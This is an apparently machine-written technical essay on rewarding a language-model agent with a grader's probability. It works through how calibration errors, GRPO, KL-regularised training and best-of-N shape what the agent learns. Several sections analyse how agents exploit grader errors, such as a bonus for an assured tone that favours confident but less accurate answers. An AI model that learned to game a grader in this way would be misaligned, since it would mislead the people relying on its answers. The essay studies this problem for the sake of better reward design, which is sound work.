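# When a grader's probability is the reward: how calibration errors distort an agent's incentives

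## What does it mean to pay an agent with a grader's probability?

In reinforcement learning, a language model repeatedly writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In some set-ups the reward is a probability. For example, the model in training (the agent) writes a solution to a mathematics problem, a second model (the grader) estimates a 0.8 probability that the solution is correct, and the agent receives a reward of 0.8. Graders make errors in these estimates, and some errors push the agent towards something other than being correct, while others only change how strongly or how evenly training pushes it.

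In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, using a grader's probability as the reward. The grader, a 26-billion-parameter model, judged only whether each solution's final answer was correct, without access to the reference answer. After 100 training steps, the agent's accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%. It reached 76.9% when the reward came from the answer key and 72.8% when it came from coin flips. So a grader's probability can replace an answer key as the reward, at least in one subject, with one random seed, and with a grader about fifteen times the size of the agent.

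The practice is older than that experiment. Agnihotri and Kapoor list eight earlier systems that use a judge model's probability as a reward. Five of them trained a language model directly on that probability, and Agnihotri and Kapoor do not report accurate probabilities for any of the five. In safety training, a classifier's probability that a response is harmful can serve as a penalty. In debate, where two agents argue opposite sides before a judge, each agent's reward can be the probability that the judge assigns to its side. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a model of how likely a person is to prefer one response to another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys this method for statisticians.

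### Notation

Let x be the prompt and y the response. The outcome c is 1 if the response is good (correct, safe, or whatever else the grader is supposed to assess) and 0 if it is not. The grader gives a reported probability p that c = 1. The true probability q is the chance that c = 1 given x and y. The grading error is p − q, which is positive when p is too high. A payoff function f turns the reported probability into the reward, r = f(p).

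The simplest payoff function gives the agent the grader's probability, p, as its reward. Others give log p, the log-odds log(p / (1 − p)), or 1 if p clears a threshold and 0 if it does not. Log-odds range from minus infinity to plus infinity. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.8 has 1.39 and 0.99 has 4.60. Log-odds arise in preference training whether or not anyone chooses them. In the standard model that Liu and colleagues describe, the first response's reward minus the second's equals the log-odds that a person prefers the first. Only differences between rewards matter in this model, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

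*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the theory, defines the equivalent of the true probability q as the best possible prediction from the available information, and notes that nobody ever observes it. People observe only outcomes. For a finished piece of arithmetic, q is 0 or 1 because the text determines whether the answer is correct, so a grader's 0.8 reflects only the grader's limits. For medical advice, q can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 because success depends on facts about the patient that are not in the text.

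*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) uses two ways to get p from a language model judge. In the first, the judge is prompted to write down a number between 0 and 1. In the second, it is prompted for a single word, Yes or No, and p is its probability for Yes divided by the sum of its probabilities for Yes and No. If those are 0.60 and 0.15, p is 0.8. Agnihotri and Kapoor then correct the raw probability by multiplying its log-odds by 1.04, subtracting 0.56 and converting the result back to a probability, so a raw reading of 0.87 becomes a reward of 0.80. They fitted both constants on 1,024 labelled responses.

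### Why pay a probability and not a verdict

The obvious alternative is a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. That is hard to beat when a program can compare a final answer with a reference or run tests on code, but many tasks have no such check. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training a judge to extend reinforcement learning to one of them, open-ended helpfulness. The judge wrote verdicts, so the example supports the need for a grader but not the use of its probability as the reward. The training also led the agent to put short answers in full sentences, and its scores fell by 24 to 38 points on tests that ask for a bare phrase from a passage.

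When a grader replaces the answer key, its judgment is sometimes uncertain, and a pass-or-fail verdict discards that uncertainty. With a cut-off at one half, solutions given probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 both receive a reward of 1, whereas using the probability itself as the reward preserves the difference.

Designers also want to give partial credit. The untrained agent failed all eight attempts on 823 of the 5,584 training problems that Agnihotri and Kapoor used. An answer key scores all eight attempts 0, so the agent has nothing to learn from, but a grader's probabilities can still differ between failed attempts. A probability of 0.8 is the grader's estimate of the chance that a solution is correct, not the fraction of it that is correct, so Agnihotri and Kapoor measured progress separately, as the expected fraction of steps before the first error. If the grader is certain that a ten-step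 solution first goes wrong at step nine, its progress is 0.8. In their mixed scheme it gets half of that, 0.4, while a correct answer gets 1. Trained only on hard problems, the agent reached 75.7% on MATH500 with this partial credit and 75.3% with the answer key alone. That difference is well within the noise, so for now the case for partial credit depends more on the reasoning behind it than on this result.

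### Calibration, calibration error and resolution

A grader is calibrated if, among the responses it scores at p, a fraction p are good. For example, four in five of the solutions it scores at 0.8 should be correct. Calibration depends on the distribution of responses, so the same grader can be calibrated on one model's answers and not on another's. It also doesn't determine a unique correct score for a given response. Gopalan and Hu point out that two calibrated forecasters can put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and 30%, because they average over different sets of days.

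The usual way to check calibration is with a reliability diagram, which *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) traces to Murphy and Winkler in 1977. The analyst sorts responses into bins by their reported probability, then plots the share of each bin that turned out good against the bin's average reported probability. A calibrated grader's points lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by how many responses it holds.

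A grader scores ten responses. Four of the five in a strong batch are good, and one of the five in a weak batch, so the base rate (the overall share of good responses) is 0.5. If the grader gives the strong batch 0.9 and the weak batch 0.3, it overstates the share of good responses in each by 0.1. Both of its points lie below the diagonal, and its ECE is 0.1.

ECE does not measure how well the scores separate good responses from bad ones. Resolution does. It is the average squared distance between the share of good responses at each score and the base rate. At both of this grader's scores, that share is 0.3 from the base rate, so its resolution is 0.09 out of a possible 0.25. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, so lower is better. It depends on both calibration and resolution, because it equals the average squared calibration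 gap, minus the resolution, plus the variance of the outcomes (here 0.25). It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its real belief.

| Grader | Number for the strong batch | Number for the weak batch | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Accurate | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
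| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Reversed | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

ECE and resolution can each mislead when read alone. The constant grader gives every response the base rate of 0.5, and it is perfectly calibrated because half of the responses are good. It therefore has a better ECE than the inflated grader, even though the inflated grader is clearly more useful. The reversed grader gets the maximum resolution because it separates the batches completely, even though it rewards the worse batch more. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) notes the same problem in an experiment on classifying blood cells, where someone who answers every trial wrongly with complete confidence gets the maximum resolution.

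*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that in small samples, the constant grader, which always states the base rate, can get a lower measured ECE than a grader that states the exact probabilities. This happens because of sampling noise. Suppose ten responses have true probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and so on to 0.95, and a grader states each one exactly. Every bin then holds a single response whose outcome is 0 or 1, and the measured ECE averages about 0.34. A grader that states 0.5 for all ten averages about 0.10.

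### Three ways to optimise an agent against the payoff

For each response the agent samples, a policy gradient method takes the grader's reward r and subtracts a baseline b, typically the average reward of recent responses. If the difference r − b, called the advantage, is positive, the algorithm changes the agent's parameters θ to make that response more probable; if it is negative, the algorithm makes the response less probable. The change in θ is proportional to (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the agent gives response y to prompt x.

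With rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 and no baseline, the algorithm would raise the probability of both responses. A baseline of 0.7 makes the advantages +0.1 and −0.1. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* why subtracting a baseline is harmless. The agent's probabilities must sum to one, so pushing every response up by an equal amount cancels out on average. As long as the baseline does not depend on which response the agent chose, subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged and only makes individual updates less noisy.

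The most common variant is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The agent writes several responses to the same prompt, 64 in their experiments. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a response counts as good only relative to the others in its group.

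*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this division gives extra weight to questions that are too easy or too hard, and proposes a version without it, Dr. GRPO. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the length of GRPO's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation, which is 0.5 for an even split and 0.33 for one against seven. Without the division, the factors are 0.25 and 0.11. Evenly split groups therefore produce the largest updates either way, though the division narrows the gap. Within a group, a lone correct answer among eight gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for a correct answer in an evenly split group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says GRPO's signal is strongest on prompts that are nearly decided, which is true of that lone answer but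 not of the group as a whole.

When rewards are probabilities, dividing by the group's standard deviation can also turn small differences between wrong answers into large advantages. Suppose a group has eight wrong answers, and the grader gives four of them a probability of 0.02 and the other four 0.04. The standard deviation is 0.01, so GRPO assigns advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if half the answers had been right and half wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor left out the division, so the same group would get advantages of −0.01 and +0.01.

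KL-regularised training penalises an agent for straying from its base policy π₀, the agent as it was before optimisation. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus 1/β times this divergence, so a larger β means stronger optimisation pressure. To get the optimal policy, multiply the base policy's probability for each response y by exp(β × reward), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this rule in two steps. At the optimum, no small shift of probability between responses improves the objective, which implies that log π(y) = log π₀(y) + β r(y) + a constant. Exponentiating both sides then gives the rule. Physicists call the result the Boltzmann distribution.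 In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak and colleagues interpret it as a Bayesian update, with the base policy as the prior and the exponential factor as the evidence.

Suppose the base policy is equally likely to give two responses, whose rewards are 0.8 and 0.3. At β = 1 the ideal agent gives the higher-reward response 62% of the time, and at β = 10 it does so 99.3% of the time. Many papers, including Korbak and colleagues', write β for the weight on the penalty, which is the inverse of the β here. The penalty weight of 0.001 in Agnihotri and Kapoor's run therefore means β = 1000, at which a difference in reward of 0.01 would multiply the relative odds of two responses by about 22,000. A run of 100 steps comes nowhere near that, so the formula describes the direction of training but not the policy at the end of the run.

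Best-of-N involves no training. The agent writes N responses and a program keeps the one that the grader scores highest. Only the order of the scores matters, so any reward function that increases with p leads to the same choice. Selection still moves the output away from the base policy. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines the usual formula for the KL divergence between the two, log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 0.64 for N = 4 and 3.17 for N = 64. The formula is accurate when N is small relative to the number of possible responses. For larger N, the true divergence levels off.

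### Calibrated graders that teach nothing

The constant grader has an ECE of zero, but it gives an agent no incentive because every response receives a reward of 0.5. In a policy gradient, the baseline is also 0.5, so every advantage is zero. Under KL regularisation, every response's probability is multiplied by the same factor, exp(β × 0.5), which cancels in normalisation and leaves the base policy unchanged. Best-of-N picks at random among N tied responses.

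Equal rewards have the same effect whatever their cause. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports training on 190 mathematics problems that a model had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The advantages vanished, and the model's remaining updates came mainly from the penalty for leaving the base policy. Groups of responses that all succeed or all fail are common in ordinary runs. Bay and Yearick estimate that, with eight responses per prompt, they would make up 44% of the groups drawn from Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems. They made up 57% of the groups in Agnihotri and Kapoor's training.

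Calibration and resolution together are still not quite enough, because resolution helps an agent only where it separates answers to the same prompt. If the strong batch in the ten-response example is five answers to an easy prompt and the weak batch is five answers to a hard one, the accurate grader gives 0.8 to every answer to the easy prompt and 0.2 to every answer to the hard prompt. Its ECE is zero, its resolution is 0.09 and its Brier score is the best in the table. But the agent does not choose its prompts, and every answer to a given prompt gets the same reward. The grader separates hard problems from easy ones, but it gives the agent the same incentive to solve them as the constant grader does.

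## Which grading errors change what the agent is pushed to do?

An agent cannot choose its prompts, so training can only move probability between answers to the same prompt. As long as every answer's reward comes from the grader, a grading error affects training only if it differs between those answers. To see why, take the simplest payoff function, r = p, and write the reported probability as p = q + e, where e is the grading error. (*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) calls the same kind of gap, between a proxy reward and the true reward, "rent".)

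### Splitting the update

Let p̄, q̄ and ē be averages over the agent's responses to one prompt. With p̄ as the baseline, the expected update is

E[(p − p̄) ∇ log π] = E[(q − q̄) ∇ log π] + E[(e − ē) ∇ log π].

The term in q is the update the agent would get if its reward were the true probability, and the term in e is what grading errors add.

If the grader adds 0.1 to the score of every answer to a prompt, then e = ē for all of them and the error term is zero. The amount can differ between prompts, so a grader that scores geometry answers too high and algebra answers too low still pushes the agent in the right direction on both. The error also cancels under KL regularisation, and it leaves best-of-N's choice unchanged because it preserves the order of the scores.

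To leave the agent's incentives unchanged, a grading error has to add the same amount to every reward, which is not always the same as adding the same amount to every probability. When the reward is the log-odds of the grader's probability, adding 0.1 to a probability of 0.5 raises the reward by 0.41, while adding it to 0.8 raises the reward by 0.81. A grader also cannot add 0.1 to the probability of an answer that should get 0.95, so the error has to shrink near the top of the scale.

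Now suppose the grader adds 0.15 to its probability for any answer written in an assured tone, and the agent can choose its tone. The agent also has two methods, a careful one that succeeds 70% of the time and a quick one that succeeds 50%. At first, it is equally likely to use each of the four combinations of method and tone.

| Response | q | p | Advantage | Part from q | Part from the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
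| Careful, plain | 0.70 | 0.70 | +0.025 | +0.100 | −0.075 |
| Careful, assured | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.175 | +0.100 | +0.075 |
| Quick, plain | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.175 | −0.100 | −0.075 |
| Quick, assured | 0.50 | 0.65 | −0.025 | −0.100 | +0.075 |

Training pushes the agent both to work carefully and to sound confident. This does not reduce accuracy here, because the agent can do both, and a careful, confident answer gets the highest reward. Accuracy suffers when the two conflict. Suppose careful work requires the agent to mention its doubts, so that no careful answer can sound confident, and the bonus for a confident tone is 0.25. The quick, confident answer then gets 0.75 and the careful, plain one gets 0.70, so the agent learns the less accurate method.

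### A fixed payoff brings constant errors back

Constant errors stop cancelling when the agent has an option whose reward does not come from the grader. Suppose it can reply "I don't know" for a fixed reward of 0.5. With an accurate grader, the agent does best to answer when its chance of being right is above 0.5. If the grader adds 0.1 to every answer, the cut-off falls to 0.4. The error is 0.1 on answers and 0 on abstentions, so it depends on which the agent chooses. Under KL regularisation, the error multiplies the odds of answering by exp(0.1β), which is about 2.7 at β = 10.

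Small errors of this kind cause only small losses. If the agent's chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the extra 0.1 makes it answer one in ten of all questions when it should have abstained. Each of those answers loses 0.05 on average relative to abstaining, so the average loss is 0.005 per question. The loss grows with the square of the error, so an inflation of 0.3 loses 0.045 per question.

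The same reasoning applies to a fixed reward for refusing a dangerous request and to a reward of zero for output that the grader cannot parse. In the second case, a grader whose probabilities are too high only strengthens the agent's incentive to produce parseable output, which the designer wants anyway.

### Errors that vary and still do little harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradients in a simplified language model with one prompt and a finite set of responses. Each response has a logit, a number whose exponential is proportional to the response's probability. If the responses share no features, training changes each logit at the rate π(y) × (r − r̄), which is the response's current probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average reward).

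An error on a response that the agent almost never writes has almost no effect. An error that leaves a bad response below the average reward is usually harmless too. If the average is 0.6, a wrong answer scored at 0.3 rather than 0 still has a negative advantage, so it still becomes less likely.

Some grading errors even help the agent find the best response. Because of the factor π(y), a common mediocre response can gain probability faster than a rare excellent one. Shang and colleagues gave the best response a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. When the mediocre response started out more likely than the best one, the agent settled on it and stalled. When they cut the mediocre response's reward to −1, a grading error of −1.8, the agent moved directly to the best response.

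Another experiment by Shang and colleagues complicates the case for partial credit. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting constraints. If the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, a reward of 0.5 for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while a reward only for meeting both could teach it both. If the two were about equally easy at the start, both schemes tended to work.

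Shang and colleagues also tried to turn the theory into a test of reward models. They trained four small language models against 13 reward models each, and modified the usual ranking test so that it did not penalize errors below the average reward. The modified test usually predicted the gains from training better than the standard one, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4, so it is still hard to pick a good grader even knowing that some errors are harmless.

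### When the agent is as good as its scores

Calibration guarantees that the optimised policy's average true quality equals its average score if two conditions hold. First, the grader must be calibrated within the prompt, meaning that for every score s, a share s of the base policy's responses to that prompt that receive score s are good. Second, optimisation must multiply each response's probability by a factor w(s) that depends only on its score.

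The proof is short. Take all the responses with score s. Optimisation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their proportions relative to each other do not change, and a share s of them are still good. Optimisation changes only how often each score occurs. Averaging over scores gives the result. In symbols, with E₀ for an average under the base policy,

E[q] = E₀[w(p) q] = E₀[w(p) E₀[q | p]] = E₀[w(p) p] = E[p].

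*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) uses the step about fixed proportions in a proof about rewards in general. Exact KL-regularised training meets the second condition because its factor is exp(βp) divided by a constant. Best-of-N also meets it. When no two responses tie, its factor is N × F(p)^(N−1), where F(p) is the share of base responses that score p or lower. Choi and colleagues derive a version for ties that also depends only on the score.

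Suppose the base policy is equally likely to give three responses, which a calibrated grader scores at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The average score is 0.5, and half of the responses are good. At β = 2, the optimal policy gives the three responses 16%, 30% and 54% of the time, which raises the average score to 0.61 and the share of good responses to 61%. At β = 10, they rise to 0.78 and 78%. Best-of-four picks the top response 65 times in 81, the middle one 15 times and the bottom one once, so the average score is 0.74 and 74% of responses are good.

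The grader can be badly wrong about individual responses. For example, it might give 0.5 to two equally common answers, one certainly right and the other certainly wrong. Both get the same factor at every β, so the errors of +0.5 and −0.5 always cancel out.

The guarantee covers the accuracy of the scores but not how much the agent improves. A grader that gives every response 0.5 satisfies it, but the agent learns nothing from that reward. An answer key, which gives correct responses a reward of 1 and the rest 0, improves the agent much more than the three-level grader does. With this reward, the optimal policy in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) multiplies every correct response's probability by e^β relative to the wrong ones. At β = 2, this raises accuracy from 50% to 88%, compared with 61% for the three-level grader.

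### How fast the average error grows

When the grader is not calibrated, a covariance gives the rate at which the scores and the true quality drift apart. Raising β by a small amount δ multiplies each response's probability by about 1 + δ(p − p̄). The average of any quantity z therefore changes by δ × Cov(p, z), with the covariance taken under the current policy. Putting p, q and p − q in place of z gives three rates:

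- the average score rises at the rate Var(p);
- the average true quality changes at the rate Cov(p, q);
- the average grading error grows at the rate Cov(p, p − q).

Choi and colleagues prove the formulas for the score and the quality, and subtracting the quality formula from the score formula gives the one for the error. If a grader is calibrated within the prompt, its average error is zero at every score, so the covariance is zero at every β. In the assured-tone example, with a bonus of 0.15, the score initially rises at a rate of 0.0156, the quality at 0.0100 and the error at 0.0056, so about 64% of the apparent improvement is real at the start.

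An agent can improve even as the grader's error grows. True quality falls only when Cov(p, q) is negative, which requires the error to grow faster than the score. Similarly, *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the true quality of best-of-N can fall as N rises only if quality decreases with score over some range.

Choi and colleagues also express the gain in terms of d, the KL divergence from the base policy. For small d, true quality rises by about √(2d) × Cov(p, q) / SD(p), where SD(p) is the standard deviation of the scores. With a calibrated grader this simplifies to √(2d) × SD(p), so for a given small d the gain depends only on how widely the scores vary within a prompt. The three-level grader's scores have a standard deviation of 0.245, so the gain at d = 0.1 is about 0.11, close to the exact result above.

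They tested a forecast of this kind, with a second-order term added, on summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They fitted it on 30% of the items and predicted the human-rated gain on the rest. It had lower error than either assuming no gain or using a forecast based only on how reliable the raters were. The tests went only up to d = 0.1, which is gentle pressure, since even best-of-two has a divergence of 0.19.

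### Where the guarantee stops

Calibration across a pool of prompts is not enough. Take an easy prompt and a hard one, with ten responses to each.

| Prompt | Score | Responses | Good responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 | 9 | 8 |
| Easy | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 9 | 1 |

Across both prompts, eight of the ten responses scored at 0.8 are good and two of the ten scored at 0.2 are good, so the grader is perfectly calibrated on the pool. Within each prompt, though, a smaller share of the responses scored at 0.8 are good than of those scored at 0.2. As optimisation pressure rises, the agent's average score goes from 0.5 to 0.8 while the share of good responses falls from 50% to 44%.

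Reweighting the whole pool by score would give the expected 80%, but it would draw the easy prompt nine times in ten. Training cannot do that, because the standard objective that Liu and colleagues give fixes the distribution of prompts. The guarantee therefore needs calibration within each prompt. This is a special case of multicalibration, which means calibration within every group in a specified collection. Checking calibration within a prompt directly takes many labelled responses to that prompt, and a reliability diagram that pools prompts cannot show the failure in the table.

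The guarantee also depends on the optimiser. In Shang and colleagues' analysis, an ordinary policy gradient without a KL penalty reweights a response at a rate that depends on the response's own probability as well as its score. Suppose an agent recalls a formula 20% of the time, writes a full derivation 10% of the time and guesses 70% of the time. The recalled formula is right with probability 0.7 and the derivation with probability 1, but the grader scores both at 0.8. The guess is right with probability 0.4, and the grader scores it at 0.4. This grader is calibrated within the prompt, since 0.8 is the correct average for the formula and the derivation together.

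At the start, the formula's logit rises twice as fast as the derivation's because the agent uses the formula twice as often. By the time the two make up two thirds of the agent's output, the formula is three times as common as the derivation, and 77.5% of the responses scored at 0.8 are correct. In the limit, the agent only recalls the formula, which scores 0.8 but has a 0.7 probability of being correct. This is still much better than the base policy, which was correct 52% of the time.

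Shared features can widen that gap. A neural network uses the same parameters for every response, so an update to one response also changes others that resemble it. In Shang and colleagues' linear model, each response's logit gets its own push plus the pushes on all the other responses, weighted by how much their features overlap. At the start, the derivation's own push is +0.028 and the guess's is −0.084. If the overlap between the two is 0.5, the guess contributes −0.042 to the derivation. The derivation's logit then falls because it is written like a guess, while the formula's logit rises, even though the derivation and the formula have the same score.

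Choi and colleagues made the only measurement of this gap. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reinforcement learning stage. When scored by a second reward model, standing in for human judgment, the trained model achieved about half the gain that exact reweighting would have produced at the same divergence. This is weak evidence about the size of the gap, because the experiment used three random seeds and a stand-in for people, but it suggests that trained policies can fall well short of the formula.

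### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a closely related problem in decision analysis. It shows that someone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth 0 and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With thirty options, it averages about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

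The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a 2007 correction, they put it at 0.54 rather than 0.22 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and at 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart.

A grader whose number is q plus random noise has the same problem. Its number is right on average for any given response, but a very high number probably includes positive noise, so the average among responses with high numbers is too high. In *Transposed conditionals, shrinkage, and direct and indirect unbiasedness*, Senn (2008) explains that an estimate can equal the truth on average even if the truth, averaged over cases with the same estimate, differs from that estimate. Calibration requires this second average to match the estimate, so it still holds when responses are selected for their high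 numbers.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior and choosing by the posterior mean, which is the expected true value given the estimate. Suppose a prompt's true probabilities average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise has the same standard deviation. A reading of 0.8 should then be lowered to 0.7, halfway to the average. If both distributions are normal, the adjusted numbers are calibrated within the prompt and the guarantee applies to them.

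When the noise is equal for all responses, this adjustment preserves their order, so best-of-N makes the same choice with or without it. The original scores exaggerate how good the chosen response is, but the choice is still sound. In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Gelman likewise says that the naive estimate is too optimistic but the decision need not be bad.

Unequal noise can also change which response is chosen. With the same prior, a reading of 0.80 with a noise of 0.2 falls to 0.64, while a reading of 0.75 with a noise of 0.05 falls only to 0.72. Without the adjustment, best-of-N picks the first response, which is worse after adjustment, and in general it favours responses that are hard to judge. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) describe a related problem in learning which treatment to give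 each patient. Optimising against a predictive model exploits the model's errors, and they argue that complex policies make this much worse.

The remedy depends on how accurate the prior is. A prior fitted to the base policy's responses may be wrong for new kinds of response that the agent starts to write during training.

### Misdirection, scale and risk

A grading error misdirects the agent when it raises the reward for something that does not raise the true probability. The bonus for an assured tone does this, and so does the grader that is calibrated on the pool but prefers the worse answers to each prompt. More optimisation makes the resulting behaviour more common. A larger penalty for moving away from the base policy can slow this, but the reward still favours the same behaviour.

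An error rescales the incentive when, within a prompt, p = a + kq for some positive k. The constant a cancels, unless the agent has an option with a fixed payoff, and k multiplies the update. Under KL regularisation, multiplying by k has the same effect as replacing β with kβ, so a grader that halves every difference needs twice the optimisation pressure to produce the same policy. Best-of-N is unaffected, and GRPO removes k when it divides by the standard deviation. If k varies between prompts and the algorithm does not divide it out, the agent learns more from some prompts than from others, though still in the right direction on each.

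An error changes the agent's attitude to risk when p is a curved function of q. If the curve always rises, a better response still gets a higher score, but the agent often has to choose a strategy before it knows how good its response will be. Suppose a safe approach always gives a response with q = 0.6, and a gamble gives 0.95 or 0.2 with equal chances, for an average of 0.575. An accurate grader rewards the safe approach more. A grader that reports q² gives the safe approach 0.36 and the gamble an average of 0.47, so the agent learns to gamble. A grader that reports the square root of q gives the safe approach 0.77 and the gamble an average of 0.71, so the agent prefers the safe approach by a wider margin than it should.

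## Does training the grader with a proper scoring rule make the agent's incentive sound?

One way to reduce grading errors is to train the grader on responses with known outcomes, using a loss that is lowest when it reports the true probability. This gives the grader the right incentive on those responses, but the agent's incentive can still be wrong because it depends on how the remaining errors differ between the answers the agent can give to the same prompt.

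### What a proper scoring rule rewards

Proper scoring rules come from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system", because it was often easier to analyse the score than the weather. Brier's alternative was the squared-error score now called the Brier score. Under it, a forecaster who cannot tell one day from another does best to state the long-run frequency of rain. If it rains on three days in ten, stating 0.3 every day gives a loss of 0.21, and stating 0.2 gives 0.22. (Brier counted rain and no rain separately, so the paper's figures are twice these.)

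Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a proper scoring rule strictly proper if reporting anything other than their real belief gives the forecaster a worse expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the theory back to McCarthy, who characterised proper scoring rules in 1956, and to Savage, who used them in 1971 as a foundation for subjective probability.

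The Brier loss is strictly proper because of a short piece of algebra. A response is good with probability q, so a grader that reports p has an expected loss of

E[(p − c)²] = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the (p − q)² term of the grader's expected loss depends on the probability p it reports. That term is zero when p equals the true probability q. If q is 0.7, the average loss is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.22 for reporting 0.8.

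Averaged over many responses, (p − q)² becomes the mean squared grading error. To split it further, let m be the share of good responses among all those that receive the same score. Then

E[(p − q)²] = E[(p − m)²] + E[(q − m)²].

The cross term vanishes because q averages to m at each score. The term in p − m measures miscalibration. The term in q − m measures how much the true probabilities vary among responses with the same score, and it equals the variance of q minus the resolution. Adding back the average of q(1 − q) gives the familiar split of the Brier score, in which the base uncertainty b(1 − b) is the variance of the outcomes at a base rate of b:

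Brier loss = E[(p − m)²] − resolution + b(1 − b).

Under exact KL-regularised training, only miscalibration within a prompt can push the agent towards worse answers. Variation in correctness among answers with the same score only gives the agent less to learn from. The Brier loss adds the two together, so a grader can lower its loss by reducing this variation without fixing the miscalibration.

A proper score also rewards accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. In 85 forecasts that Brier tabulates, it rained only half the time when forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more.

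### A scoring rule as a mixture of decisions

Strictly proper scoring rules differ in which errors they penalise most. The standard way to compare them, from Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), is to treat each rule as a weighted mixture of accept-or-reject decisions.

Suppose a user accepts a response whenever the grader's probability is above a threshold t. Accepting a bad response costs t, and rejecting a good one costs 1 − t. With these costs, a user who knew q would accept exactly when q is above t. Now add up the costs over all thresholds, giving each threshold a weight w(t):

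- if the response is good, the loss is the integral of (1 − t) w(t) from p to 1;
- if the response is bad, the loss is the integral of t w(t) from 0 to p.

A constant weight of 2 gives (1 − p)² and p², which is the Brier loss. A weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) gives −log p and −log(1 − p), which is the log loss. The log loss therefore weights thresholds of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 by 4, 11 and 101, while the Brier loss weights each of them by 2.

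A grading error adds to the expected loss only at thresholds between p and q, where it changes the decision. Under the Brier loss, an error of 0.09 adds 0.0081 wherever it occurs. Under the log loss, reporting 0.59 when q is 0.5 adds 0.016, and reporting 0.99 when q is 0.9 adds 0.144, about nine times as much. The log loss therefore penalises errors more heavily near certainty, where a strongly optimised agent's scores tend to end up. But both losses treat each response as a separate decision to accept or reject, while training compares answers to the same prompt.

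### Equal losses, opposite incentives

As before, the agent starts out equally likely to work carefully (right 70% of the time) or quickly (right 50% of the time). The last column of the table gives its accuracy after KL-regularised training at β = 10, with the grader's probability as the reward.

| Grader | Careful (q = 0.7) | Quick (q = 0.5) | Brier loss | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
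| Uniformly high | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.2525 | 68% |
| Skewed | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.2525 | 55% |
| Constant | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.2400 | 60% |

The uniformly high grader and the skewed grader are both off by 0.15 on every response, so they have equal Brier losses. The Brier loss squares each error, which removes its sign, but the signs affect what the agent learns. The uniformly high grader's errors all have the same sign, so they cancel in the comparison between careful and quick work, and the agent learns to work carefully. The skewed grader's errors have opposite signs and don't cancel, so the agent learns to work quickly.

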